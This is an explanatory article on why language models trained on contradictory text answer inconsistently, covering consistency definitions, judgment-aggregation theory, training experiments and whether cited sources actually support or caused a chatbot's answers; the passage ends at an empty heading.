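# Consistency of knowledge in language models trained on contradictory text, and whether their answers match the sources they cite

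## What counts as consistent, and what counts as supported by a source

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way, and people now use them to look things up. However, the models learn from texts that contradict one another, so a model might answer the same question differently at different times. Many chatbots also add footnotes to their answers, but the cited page may not support the answer.

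### How a model comes to carry two dates

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a model receives the opening of a document and predicts what comes next. The document may be a book, a news article, a piece of code or a conversation on a web forum (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that any such collection of text contains errors and half-truths. Predicting an author's mistake lowers the model's training penalty just as predicting a correct statement does.

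Take an invented case. The Dunmarrow Bridge opened in 1931, and the local newspapers and the county archive give that year. A guidebook misprinted it as 1932, and several travel sites copied the guidebook. Suppose that seven in ten of the training passages containing the words "The Dunmarrow Bridge opened in" go on with 1931, and three in ten with 1932. The usual penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives 1931 a probability of q and 1932 the rest, its average penalty is

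−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is smallest at q = 0.7. A model that did its training task perfectly would therefore carry both dates, at 70% and 30%. Real text is messier, because the surrounding words give hints: a passage that sounds like a guidebook makes 1932 likelier, so the split moves with the wording.

In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its parameters to make the assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. Marks and his co-authors regard this as refining the Assistant, one of the many characters the model learned to imitate, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Post-training can shift the 70–30 split without anyone having to go back through the pretraining text and settle who was right about the bridge.

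When a user asks for the date, the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn, and raising it makes the other tokens more likely. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is what a temperature of zero is meant to do. With ordinary sampling from the 70–30 split, about seven users in ten get 1931 and the rest get 1932. The model then computes every later token with that year already in the text, so the rest of the reply tends to fit it. Two users can therefore get replies that each read well but contradict each other.

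A workable definition of such a model's belief about the bridge is the probability it gives to a statement about the bridge being true, as read from its answers or its token probabilities. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) gives a similar behavioural definition, in which a model believes a statement if it consistently outputs it when asked directly. Neither definition settles whether models believe anything in the ordinary sense. Philosophers dispute this partly because a belief is a state whose correctness depends on whether it is true, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) stresses.

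### Four kinds of consistency

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature since 2019 and finds no agreed definition of consistency, and some definitions that contradict each other. "Self-consistency" has been used in at least three ways, which narrower terms can distinguish. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports its use for deductive reasoning without self-contradiction. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any required relation between a model's answers to related inputs. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), a "self-consistent" error is a wrong answer that the model repeats across samples.

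| Term | What has to agree | A failure on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat consistency | Answers to the identical question, asked again | 1931 on Monday, 1932 on Tuesday |
| Paraphrase consistency | Answers to questions that mean the same | "When did it open?" gets 1931; "What was its opening year?" gets 1932 |
| Logical consistency | Answers to related questions, which must be able to be true together | "It opened in 1931", then "No" to "Was it open by the end of 1931?" |
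| Probabilistic coherence | Probabilities of related statements, which must obey the axioms of probability | 70% for "it opened by the end of 1931", 50% for "it opened after 1931" |

Repeat and paraphrase consistency are easy to confuse because a failure of either shows up as a changed answer to what a person would call the same question. Greedy decoding should in principle make a model perfectly repeat-consistent, because the same input always yields the same most likely token. The model still gives 1932 a 30% probability, but no user sees that answer. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee paraphrase consistency, because a change of wording gives the model a different input and so a different distribution. A tester who asks two paraphrases once each, with sampling switched on, cannot tell whether the wording or the sampling caused a difference, and would have to repeat each wording many times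 to find out. Novikova and colleagues warn that repeated sampling at high temperature makes a model produce tokens it would normally avoid, and can make it look less consistent than it is in normal use.

Logical consistency includes several requirements. If a statement is true, its negation must be false. If a model accepts that X implies Y and that Y implies Z, it should accept that X implies Z. If a relation runs both ways, swapping the two items should not change the answer. Pres and colleagues express such requirements in one form: whenever the inputs stand in some relation R, the outputs must stand in a matching relation S. When both relations are "means the same", this is paraphrase consistency. When both are "contradicts", the model must not call two contradictory statements true. A single answer can therefore neither pass nor fail. An examiner who marks answers one at a time may notice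 that an answer of 1932 is wrong, but cannot notice that it clashes with an answer given elsewhere.

Probabilistic coherence extends the idea to a model that is unsure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the axioms: a probability lies between 0 and 1, a tautology has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. The bridge is open, so it opened either by the end of 1931 or later. The probabilities of those two statements must therefore add up to 100%, but in the table they add up to 120%.

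A standard way to measure how bad that is, which goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, is to treat the probabilities as prices for bets. A bookmaker sells two tickets, one for each statement, and each pays 1 if its statement is true. A buyer who accepts the model's figures pays 0.70 + 0.50 = 1.20 and collects exactly 1, whatever the archive shows. A set of bets that loses money in every possible case is called a Dutch book, and probabilities that expose their holder to one are incoherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. Here the profit is 0.20 on two unit stakes, so the score is 0.10. This is also the distance to the nearest coherent figures, 60% and 40%, which each differ from the originals by ten points. If a model gives every statement a probability of either 0 or 1, coherence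 reduces to logical consistency.

### Accuracy and calibration

A model can pass all four tests and still be wrong. One that learned about the bridge only from the guidebook would give the wrong date, 1932, every time and in every wording, deny that the bridge was open in 1931, and put 100% on its date. *Too Consistent to Detect* strictly defines such a case as one where the greedy answer is incorrect and fifteen further samples at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same as the greedy one. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by precisely 150%, a forecast that is perfectly coherent but absurd.

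A model can also be inconsistent even when its most common answer is correct. The 70–30 model gives the correct year more often than not. If an operator asked it a hundred times and took the majority answer, that answer would almost certainly be right, but about three in ten users are still told 1932.

A model that answered every question correctly would also be logically consistent, because true statements never contradict each other. A contradiction therefore proves that at least one answer is wrong, but doesn't show which. This makes consistency tests attractive, since testers can find errors without an answer key. However, a model can pass with any number of wrong answers, as long as its answers don't contradict each other.

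Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated probabilities and how often the statements turn out true, so measuring it requires knowing the correct answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier, which should be right on 80% of the pictures it classifies with 80% confidence. Calibration applies to a whole collection of questions, so a single answer cannot be well or badly calibrated.

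For models that answer in free text, Nakkiran and colleagues measure confidence by sampling many replies to a question, grouping those with the same meaning ("Paris" with "It's Paris"), and taking the largest group's share. By this measure, a calibrated model's answers will vary between runs whenever it is less than certain. The bridge model has a confidence of 70%, and it is well calibrated if, across all the questions where its most common answer makes up 70% of the samples, that answer is right 70% of the time. Some of the variation that annoys users therefore accurately reflects divided evidence, and greedy decoding removes this visible sign of doubt. It would be better to express the uncertainty in a sentence such as "probably 1931, though some guidebooks give 1932", which a model could repeat word for word on every run.

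### Memory and retrieval

So far the bridge model has answered from parametric memory, which is what a model learned in training and can state without looking anything up. Many current systems add retrieval, in which software fetches documents from the web or a private collection and places them in the model's input before it answers. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, but the probabilities of the next token now depend on the fetched text as well as the parameters.

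*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), describes three kinds of contradiction. A fetched page may contradict the model's memory. Two fetched pages may contradict each other, as the archive and a travel site do about the bridge. The model's memory may also contradict itself, which shows when the answer changes with the phrasing of the question. The survey traces this third kind to inconsistencies in the pretraining text.

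A model's consistency affects the reliability of its citations because the model can answer from memory as well as from the source it cites. If a person who had never heard of the Dunmarrow Bridge looked up its date, they could only have got it from the page. A model that cites the same page also has its own memory of the bridge, possibly a contradictory one, so the date could have come from either.

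### Four questions about a footnote

For example, a user might ask a web-searching assistant when the Dunmarrow Bridge opened. The assistant replies that it opened in 1931, with a footnote to a page called "Bridges of the County" on the county archive's site.

Does the source exist? A model can produce a plausible title or web address token by token, as it produces any other text. If the archive has no such page, the footnote is an invented reference, a citation to a work or address that does not exist. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider these relatively easy to spot, since anyone who follows the link comes away with nothing. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering with fetched documents.)

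A citation can also be judged by whether its source is suitable. Suppose the footnote had led to a hotel's website advertising rooms "overlooking our famous bridge, opened in 1931". The page is real and the year is right, but an advertisement is a weak source for a date in a history book. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, judge suitability by comparing the subject of the question with the type of publication, so a personal blog may be suitable for everyday cooking but not for medicine. They separately score whether the page's purpose fits what the user wanted, which would catch an advertisement cited in answer to a factual question.

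A source supports a claim if the cited page states or implies it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) tests this by asking whether an ordinary reader would agree with a sentence such as "According to this page, the Dunmarrow Bridge opened in 1931." The reader may do some reasoning, so a page stating that "the bridge opened four years after the flood of 1927" supports the claim. "Workmen finished the bridge in late 1931" is not enough, because the bridge may not have opened until the following spring. The claim must also be complete, so before checking "It opened that year," the reader has to fill in the bridge and the year from the rest of the conversation.

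Many of the difficult cases fall between full support and none. If the archive page reads "probably opened in 1931", the answer has dropped a qualifier, and Seo and colleagues use a five-level scale to accommodate such cases. In *LegalCiteTrust*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) study legal research reports and divide support into fidelity, which is whether the report describes the source accurately, and applicability, which is whether the source supports the particular claim for which the report cites it. A report can describe a statute correctly and then draw a stronger conclusion from it than the statute allows. They multiply each citation's scores for existence, fidelity and applicability, so a zero on any one of them makes the citation's overall score zero.

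A source can also support a false answer. If the assistant had answered 1932 and cited the guidebook, the citation would have passed Rashkin and colleagues' test, but the answer would have been false. They deliberately leave the quality of the source and the truth of the claim to other measures.

Citation faithfulness is whether the model drew a claim from the page it cites. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe a citation marker as a promise about where the sentence came from. The assistant may have taken 1931 from its parametric memory and then attached the archive page because it looked like a match, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The footnote exists, suits the question and supports the claim, so the reader can't tell it from a faithful one. But if the assistant recalls 1932 on another run, it could attach the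 same page because the page mentions the Dunmarrow Bridge and its opening. The reader would then have a wrong date attributed to a respectable source.

Wallat and colleagues formally define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. It is more useful to keep support separate from causal effect, because a model can draw on a page and still produce a statement that the page doesn't support.

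A reader can settle most or all of the first three questions by opening the page, but the fourth requires an experiment on the model. One could change 1931 to 1934 in the assistant's copy of the archive page, change nothing else, and ask again. If the assistant still answers 1931, with the same footnote, the second date did not come from the page, which is good evidence that the first did not either. If the answer changes to 1934, the page can affect the answer. That does not quite prove that the original date came from the page, because a model might answer from memory when its memory and the page agree, and use the page's date only when they differ.

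## Theory: how consistent authors can add up to an inconsistent model

### Why an ideal model copies frequencies

In the Dunmarrow Bridge example, where q is the probability that the model gives to 1931, the average penalty is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The slope of that expression is

−0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q),

which is zero only at q = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the penalty there is 0.61. A model that gave 1931 a probability of 99% would have a penalty of 1.39, because the passages with 1932 would cost it so much. A model that commits to the better-supported date therefore does worse at its training task, even though the date is correct.

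The same holds for any number of possible next tokens. Suppose that after a certain context, token i comes next in a share pᵢ of the training passages, and the model gives it a probability of qᵢ. The average penalty is the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. A model that matched the shares exactly would have a penalty of −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and any other model exceeds that by

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

Because log x is never more than x − 1, this excess is at least Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ), which is zero. It equals zero only if every qᵢ equals pᵢ. An ideal model, meaning one with unlimited capacity that is trained to the minimum loss, therefore gives each next token a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus, after every context the corpus contains. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the ideal model also generates each document with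 the same frequency as it has in the corpus.

The penalty has no term for contradictions between one answer and another.

### Three consistent authors

A model can learn contradictory answers even from a corpus in which no author contradicts himself. Suppose three authors write equally often about the latitudes of places A, B and C, and each ranks them differently from north to south.

| | A is north of B | B is north of C | C is north of A |
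|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 (A, B, C) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Author 2 (B, C, A) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Author 3 (C, A, B) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each author's own answers are consistent, and two of the three authors agree with each statement in the table. But the majority answers put A north of B, B north of C and C north of A, which is impossible.

Condorcet described this cycle in the 18th century for voters ranking candidates. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) treats it as one case of the discursive dilemma, in which majority voting on linked statements turns consistent individual views into an inconsistent collective one. Betz and Richardson (2022) applied the idea to language models in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*. They expected a model's confidence in a sentence to follow the share of training texts that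 present it as true, and later trained small models on texts by invented authors to check. Their opening example is XLM-RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, which put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. (Berlin is actually the northernmost.) This is the kind of cycle that majority voting can produce, but it could have another cause, and checking would require a count of how often the training texts put each city north of another.

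The dilemma arises only with three or more linked statements, because two statements that contradict each other cannot both win more than half the votes. A model that followed majorities would therefore pass every test that pairs a statement with its negation, but could still fail a test that uses three linked statements.

The philosophers List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that majority voting is not the only method with this defect. Their theorem covers any set of questions that includes two independent statements and their conjunction. Suppose one text describes the Dunmarrow Bridge as steel and opened in 1931, another as steel and opened in 1932, and a third as iron and opened in 1931. Two of the three texts support "steel" and two support "1931", but only one supports both.

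List and Pettit place three conditions on the method that combines the authors' views:

- Universal domain: it works for every possible combination of consistent individual views.
- Anonymity: it gives no author more weight than another.
- Systematicity: it decides each statement by the votes on that statement alone, and uses the same rule for all of them.

No method that meets these three conditions can guarantee a collective set of answers that is complete, consistent and closed under logical deduction. A model that answered every question according to the balance of texts on that question would meet the conditions, so its answers would contradict each other for some corpora.

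Trusting some authors more than others, which gives up anonymity, does not always restore consistency. Suppose the three authors on latitude get weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. The three statements still have majorities, of 70%, 70% and 60%, so the cycle remains. List reports a stronger theorem by Pauly and van Hees: a method that drops anonymity but keeps the other conditions must be a dictatorship, in which one author's views always decide. For a model, that would mean taking every answer from a single source.

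A higher threshold removes the contradiction, but the threshold needed rises with the length of the cycle. If the method accepts a statement only when more than two-thirds of the authors support it, three statements can no longer form a cycle. But fifty authors can rank fifty places so that each statement in a cycle of fifty has 98% support, and the method must then require more than 98% support to prevent the cycle. A model with such a threshold would have to decline to answer most disputed questions.

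### Coherent probabilities, contradictory answers

List and Pettit's theorem covers only yes-or-no judgements, not degrees of confidence. This limits what it shows about language models, because an ideal model assigns probabilities.

Suppose each of the three authors is certain of his ranking. Each then gives every statement in the table a probability of 0 or 1, and the average for each statement is 2/3. These averages satisfy the probability axioms. If every author's probabilities for two incompatible statements add up to his probability that one or the other is true, the averages add up in the same way, and averaging preserves the other axioms too. List notes that any weighted average of coherent probability functions is coherent.

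The betting test gives the same result. Three tickets at 2/3 each cost 2 in total, and exactly two of them pay out if any of the three authors is right, so the buyer breaks even and there is no guaranteed loss. No ranking makes all three statements true, so coherent probabilities for them can add up to at most 2, which these already do. At 70% each, the tickets would cost 2.10 but could never pay more than 2, so a model that gave those probabilities would be incoherent.

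The contradiction therefore arises when someone turns each 2/3 probability into a "yes". Greedy decoding does this if a user asks the three questions in separate conversations, because "yes" is the more probable answer every time. Sampling at other temperatures changes how often the answers clash. A tester who writes down only the most probable answers will find that the model contradicts itself, even though the token probabilities, 67% for each "yes", are coherent.

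*From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List, 2018) shows that the options for a better conversion rule are very limited. The proportions of authors who support various statements behave formally like probabilities, so an impossibility theorem from the theory of voting carries over. Except in limiting cases, there is no rule that works for all coherent probabilities, always yields complete and consistent beliefs, accepts statements with probability 1 and rejects those with probability 0, and decides each statement by its own probability alone. If the rule may leave some questions open but must accept whatever follows from the statements it accepts, the only one left accepts just the statements with probability 1.

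The rule could instead combine several statements at once. For instance, it could choose a single ranking of A, B and C and use that ranking to answer all three questions. Language models can naturally do something similar because they compute each new token from the text so far.

### How the context can select an author

Suppose a user asks the ideal model all three questions in one conversation, and the conversation resembles documents in which a single author answers all three. At first, each author is equally likely, so the model answers "yes" to "Is A north of B?" with probability 2/3. If it answers "yes", that rules out Author 2. Authors 1 and 3 remain equally likely and disagree about whether B is north of C, so the model answers "yes" to that question with probability 1/2. If it answers "yes" again, only Author 1 fits, and the model must answer "no" to whether C is north of A. If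 it answers "no", only Author 3 fits, and the last answer must be "yes". If the first answer is "no", only Author 2 fits, and the other two answers must be "yes".

Every conversation therefore ends with one author's consistent ranking, and each ranking comes up a third of the time. This follows from the cross-entropy result, since an ideal model generates whole documents at their frequency in the corpus, and no document in the corpus contains a cycle. Contradictions appear only between separate conversations.

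The order of the questions can still affect the outcome. With greedy decoding, a conversation that opens with "Is A north of B?" can never produce Author 2's ranking, because the first answer is always "yes", and one that opens with "Is B north of C?" can never produce Author 3's. List describes the same weakness in committees that vote on linked questions one by one and let earlier decisions bind later ones. Whoever chooses the order of the questions can steer the result.

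This account goes back at least to *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), which describes an imaginary encyclopaedia where each article has a single author of one of three kinds. Some authors believe one set of statements, some believe another, and some believe everything in both sets, even where they conflict. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without author labels. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple classifier identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

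Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything on which its authors disagree, and that only the authors it simulates have beliefs. *GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, an informal online essay about an early OpenAI model, compares asking what such a model believes to asking what a library believes, since a library can hold books that contradict each other. The essay also observes that the style of a text can affect which belief the model expresses, so a flat-earth rant gets a different continuation from a passage written like a school science book. On this view, the model's 67% for "A is north of B" measures the share of its authors who would agree. That figure satisfies the working definition of a belief even though no author in the corpus is 67% sure.

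In Andreas's account, the context selects one author at a time. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that it can select a whole group, such as sources that are usually truthful. A model could then favour a true statement over a myth that is more common in the corpus, provided the question resembles text that truthful sources write. This works only if truthful sources have something in common besides being right, such as a formal style. Otherwise the model cannot connect a reliable medical site with a reliable history book.

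To test the idea, Joshi and colleagues took Alpaca, a chat model, and trained it further on truthful answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. An automated judge then rated 74% of its answers to other, unrelated questions as truthful, up from 39%. Training it on false answers instead lowered the figure to 10%. These shifts on unrelated topics are hard to explain if the model only stores and counts separate facts. But the researchers acknowledge that "no" is often the correct answer in this set of questions, so the model could simply have learned to say "no" more often. On a different set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on falsehoods still lowered it to 31%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can switch to an untruthful group than to a truthful one.

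Author selection predicts that a model should contradict itself less within a conversation than between conversations, and that more context about the supposed author should make it more consistent. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) applies the second prediction by recommending a long narrative backstory to hold a pretrained model to roughly one person. The selection is imperfect, because models sometimes write text that no author with coherent beliefs would write. Andreas opens with an example from a version of GPT-3, in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, but her mother always made it for her when she was a child.

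The account's implications for a finished chatbot are less clear. If post-training refines one character, the Assistant, as Marks and his co-authors propose, users should always be talking to the same author, and contradictions between conversations should become rarer. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the Assistant as an assembly of fragments from many speakers. Such a character could take "A is north of B" from Author 1, "B is north of C" from Author 2 and "C is north of A" from Author 3, and the cycle would then appear within a single conversation. Anthropic itself doubts whether the persona account will still describe future assistants well, since longer and more intensive post-training may make them less like characters from the pretraining text.

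### Whether truth is cheaper to encode

An ideal model reproduces the corpus's errors along with its truths, but a real one has limited capacity and has to answer questions that were not in its training data. Training may therefore favour whatever is easiest to compress.

A token with probability q takes −log₂ q bits to encode, so a model that lowers its cross-entropy also shortens the code for its training text. Consistent facts can be encoded in fewer bits. For example, a thousand places form 499,500 pairs, and recording arbitrary answers to "Which is further north?" takes one bit per pair. If the answers are consistent, they all follow from a single ranking of the places, which takes about 8,500 bits. Answers that contain cycles don't fit any ranking, so they can't be encoded this way.

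*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) sets out the argument using a corpus in which every problem appears once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The total code has four parts: the correct rule, the system behind the wrong answers, a record of which system produced each answer, and the bits needed to specify each answer once its system is known. For 1,000 multiplication problems, one short rule yields all the correct answers. If each wrong answer is a random choice from 16 possible errors, specifying it takes four bits, or 4,000 bits for all of them. But if every wrong answer is the correct one plus 10, a second short rule yields them all, and the wrong answers take about as few bits to encode as the correct ones.

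The account therefore predicts that a model should resist scattered mistakes but not a systematic false doctrine, even when the two are equally common. It makes no prediction about the three authors, because their rankings are equally short. It also gives no reason to expect 1931 over 1932 if the bridge's opening date is an isolated fact. It would predict 1931 only if other facts in the corpus depended on that date, such as a newspaper's count of the years between the 1927 flood and the opening.

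Plain frequency matching can look much like a preference for truth. If half the answers in the corpus are correct and the other half are spread evenly over 16 errors, a model that copies these frequencies assigns the correct answer a probability of 50% and each error about 3%. Greedy decoding then always returns the correct answer because the errors disagree with one another, and compression plays no part. Evidence for compression would have to show the model assigning the correct answer more probability than all the errors combined. Krestnikov raises this objection to his own earlier measurements. The compression account also predicted that longer, more complicated false rules would do worse, but he withdrew that claim after his experiments did not support it. He now treats compression as a motivation for the research rather than a measured mechanism.

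### Contradictions from consistent texts

On the recall account, unlike the earlier explanations, a model can give contradictory answers even when its training texts agree. It may store a fact so that one wording of a question retrieves it and another does not. Suppose only a handful of training texts gave the Dunmarrow Bridge's opening date, all with the words "opened in 1931". A user who asked when the bridge "was inaugurated" might get another bridge's date.

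If a model copies the balance of the texts, seven passages against three produce the same 70–30 split as 7,000 against 3,000. If the model has trouble recalling the date, the absolute number matters too, because repetition strengthens the association between the bridge and its date. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model may spread its probability over several answers: it may have seen too little text about a fact, or it may have learned competing versions. In both cases, the tester sees only that the answers vary. In the paper's tests, models showed more internal conflict on facts that had changed over time or were in dispute than on facts with a single settled answer, as one would expect if disagreement in the corpus matters.

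Other failures are hard to explain by disagreement between authors. Betz and Richardson review earlier work in which models had trouble with negation, and in which misleading words placed before a question changed the answer. Almost no author believes both a statement and its negation, and a majority of authors cannot support both. When a model affirms both, there must therefore be another explanation, and poor recall is an obvious candidate.

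Removing every contradiction from the training texts would help distinguish the accounts. A model that only copied frequencies or imitated single authors should then stop contradicting itself. On the recall account, it would keep contradicting itself, most often about rare facts and in unusual wordings. Adding more paraphrases of a true statement should help recall, but if the false statement gained paraphrases in the same proportion, a 70–30 split between them would stay the same.

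### What the idealisations leave out

The cross-entropy result determines the model's probabilities only for contexts that occur in the corpus. Most questions that users type don't appear there word for word, so the answers depend on how the network generalises, which the derivation doesn't cover. A 70–30 split among statements about the bridge won't necessarily produce a 70–30 split among answers to a new question about it.

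The voting argument also assumes that every author has a view and expresses it, but real authors write nothing about most subjects. In Betz and Richardson's experiments, a model's confidence stayed close to the authors' votes only where most authors had a view they could express. In practice, authors also don't have exactly one vote each. The travel sites that copied the guidebook's misprint each added a vote for 1932 without adding any evidence, and a developer who deletes duplicate pages before training removes votes.

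Disagreement in real texts may also be too orderly to produce many cycles. List and Pettit describe a condition under which majority voting is always consistent. If the authors can be ordered in a line so that, for each statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other, the majority agrees with the author in the middle. Political opinions that run from left to right nearly meet this condition. On well-documented facts, such as the latitudes of capital cities, nearly all authors agree anyway. Betz and Richardson accordingly offer the discursive dilemma as an addition to other explanations, and leave open how much of the inconsistency in large models it explains.

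Finally, post-training replaces the goal of matching a corpus's frequencies, so the 70–30 result no longer applies. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, one strong aim of this stage is to get substantially similar responses to the same prompt, which is repeat consistency. A model could meet this aim perfectly by answering "yes" every time to each of the three questions about A, B and C.

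## Training experiments with contradictory texts

A commercial pretraining corpus is too large, and usually too secret, for outsiders to count how often its texts contradict one another about a given fact. Some researchers therefore write their own corpus, usually about invented people or simple mathematics, and train a model on it. Because they know exactly which contradictions it contains, they can compare the model's probabilities with the texts it was trained on.

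### Simulated authors

Betz and Richardson tested the voting account in 2022. Their program simulated groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors, each of whom ranked some of the same 200 items. The authors wrote in an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which one can read as "is taller than" and "is shorter than". Each author's ranking was consistent, and each author wrote only statements that agreed with it. The authors also drew conclusions in their texts, such as "a is taller than b, b is taller than c, so a is taller than c". In half of the groups, authors could compare only items that were fairly close together in their ranking, so a reader had to infer the other comparisons. The researchers created 120 groups, had each one produce 101,000 short texts, and trained a separate network from scratch on each group's output.

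To measure a model's belief about two items, the researchers hid the relation between the two names and took the model's probability for "is taller than". They compared this with the share of authors' votes for that relation, splitting an author's vote equally if the author had no view to express. When more than two-thirds of the authors had a view they could express, the model typically differed from the vote by 10 to 16 percentage points. When no author did, the vote was 50% by definition, and the models typically differed from it by 34 to 44 points. The models were therefore often close to certain about pairs that no author had compared, though some of that confidence may be justified because a chain of other comparisons can link such a pair.

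The researchers then tested the models for contradictions, using sets of three statements that cannot all be true. The worst models failed about one test in five. Groups whose votes clashed more often tended to produce models that failed more often, with a correlation of 0.54 across the 120 groups. Betz and Richardson conclude, for lack of another explanation, that the models had run into the discursive dilemma. But that correlation leaves about 70% of the variation between models unexplained, and a corpus with a lot of disagreement might simply be harder to learn.

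Their test is also stricter than the probability axioms. It comes from fuzzy logic, in which truth is a matter of degree, and a model fails if its two lowest probabilities for the three statements add up to more than 1. The axioms require only that all three add up to no more than 2. The averages of 2/3 in the latitude example satisfy the axioms but fail the fuzzy test by a wide margin. Probabilities of 30%, 80% and 90% also fail it, although they satisfy the axioms and the most probable answers (no, yes, yes) don't contradict each other. The one-in-five figure therefore includes harmless cases as well as real incoherence, and the published results do not separate them.

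In the second half of the study, the models trained on their own writing. At each of 600 steps, the researchers prompted a model with statements to which it gave a high probability, let it continue the text, and trained it on the best-scoring continuations. For models first trained on texts from groups of 15 strongly disagreeing authors who could compare only nearby items, this cut the failure rate from about 15% to under 4%. Further training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement.

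Betz and Richardson's explanation is that the models had learned from the authors how to draw conclusions. A continuation would sometimes reach a statement that followed from earlier ones but that the model gave a low probability when tested on it separately. Training on this text then raised the probability. A model could also pass the fuzzy test by giving every statement a probability of 50%, and confidence did drop sharply at first in the many models that began with more extreme probabilities than their authors' votes. However, it then gradually rose again without the contradictions returning, so the models had not simply become less certain.

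This invented world had no correct ranking, so the experiment cannot show whether such training makes a model more accurate. A model that starts from a false belief could draw further conclusions from it and become consistent but wrong.

### Right and wrong answers in the same corpus

Krestnikov used corpora in which one of the conflicting answers is correct. His main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution. He trained networks of 3.5 to 86 million parameters on it from scratch, so they could not have learned any mathematics elsewhere.

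Studies in this field usually measure pair accuracy, the percentage of problems for which the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text can score 100% when the errors are scattered across many wrong solutions, because each of these is less probable than the correct one.

Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his error generator could have produced for a problem, 12 on average, and calculates the aggregate share:

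P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …].

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the mistakes can take.

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: aggregate share | One false rule: aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
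| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, nine points more than if it had matched the frequencies in its training text. Pair accuracy makes this advantage look four times as large. Small networks also spread probability over solutions absent from their training text, so the smaller models' low shares don't mean that they gave more probability to the errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus without errors, one with 3.5 million parameters assigned only 64.1% to the correct solution, while one with 86 million assigned 99.7%. On a second corpus, where each problem came with only one solution, either correct or wrong, the share was 59.4% at 86 million parameters and above 50% for models with 12 million or more.

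In the last column of the table, all the mistakes for one type of problem follow the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Each problem then has only one wrong solution, and the correct one loses its advantage. The shares are slightly under 50% mainly because the wrong solutions were about half a token shorter, and shorter texts get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct one's share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. Krestnikov found much the same with Wikipedia paragraphs in which he consistently replaced some names, for example every "France" with "Japan". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs ranked the original first in 46% to 49% of pairs.

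One false rule did worse than the correct one. It made only the first multiplication in each solution wrong and left the other steps correct, and at 86 million parameters the correct solution had a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it remains unclear which properties let a false rule do as well as a correct one.

Whether errors are scattered or systematic also affects the answers a user would see. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with the false rules. Random errors are split among different wrong answers, which may explain this gap too. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes a similar effect in models that learn from fallible experts. A model sampled at a low temperature can outperform the experts, provided their errors are uncorrelated. The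 travel sites that copied the guidebook's date for the Dunmarrow Bridge do not meet this condition because they all repeat the same error.

### When the model can predict the error

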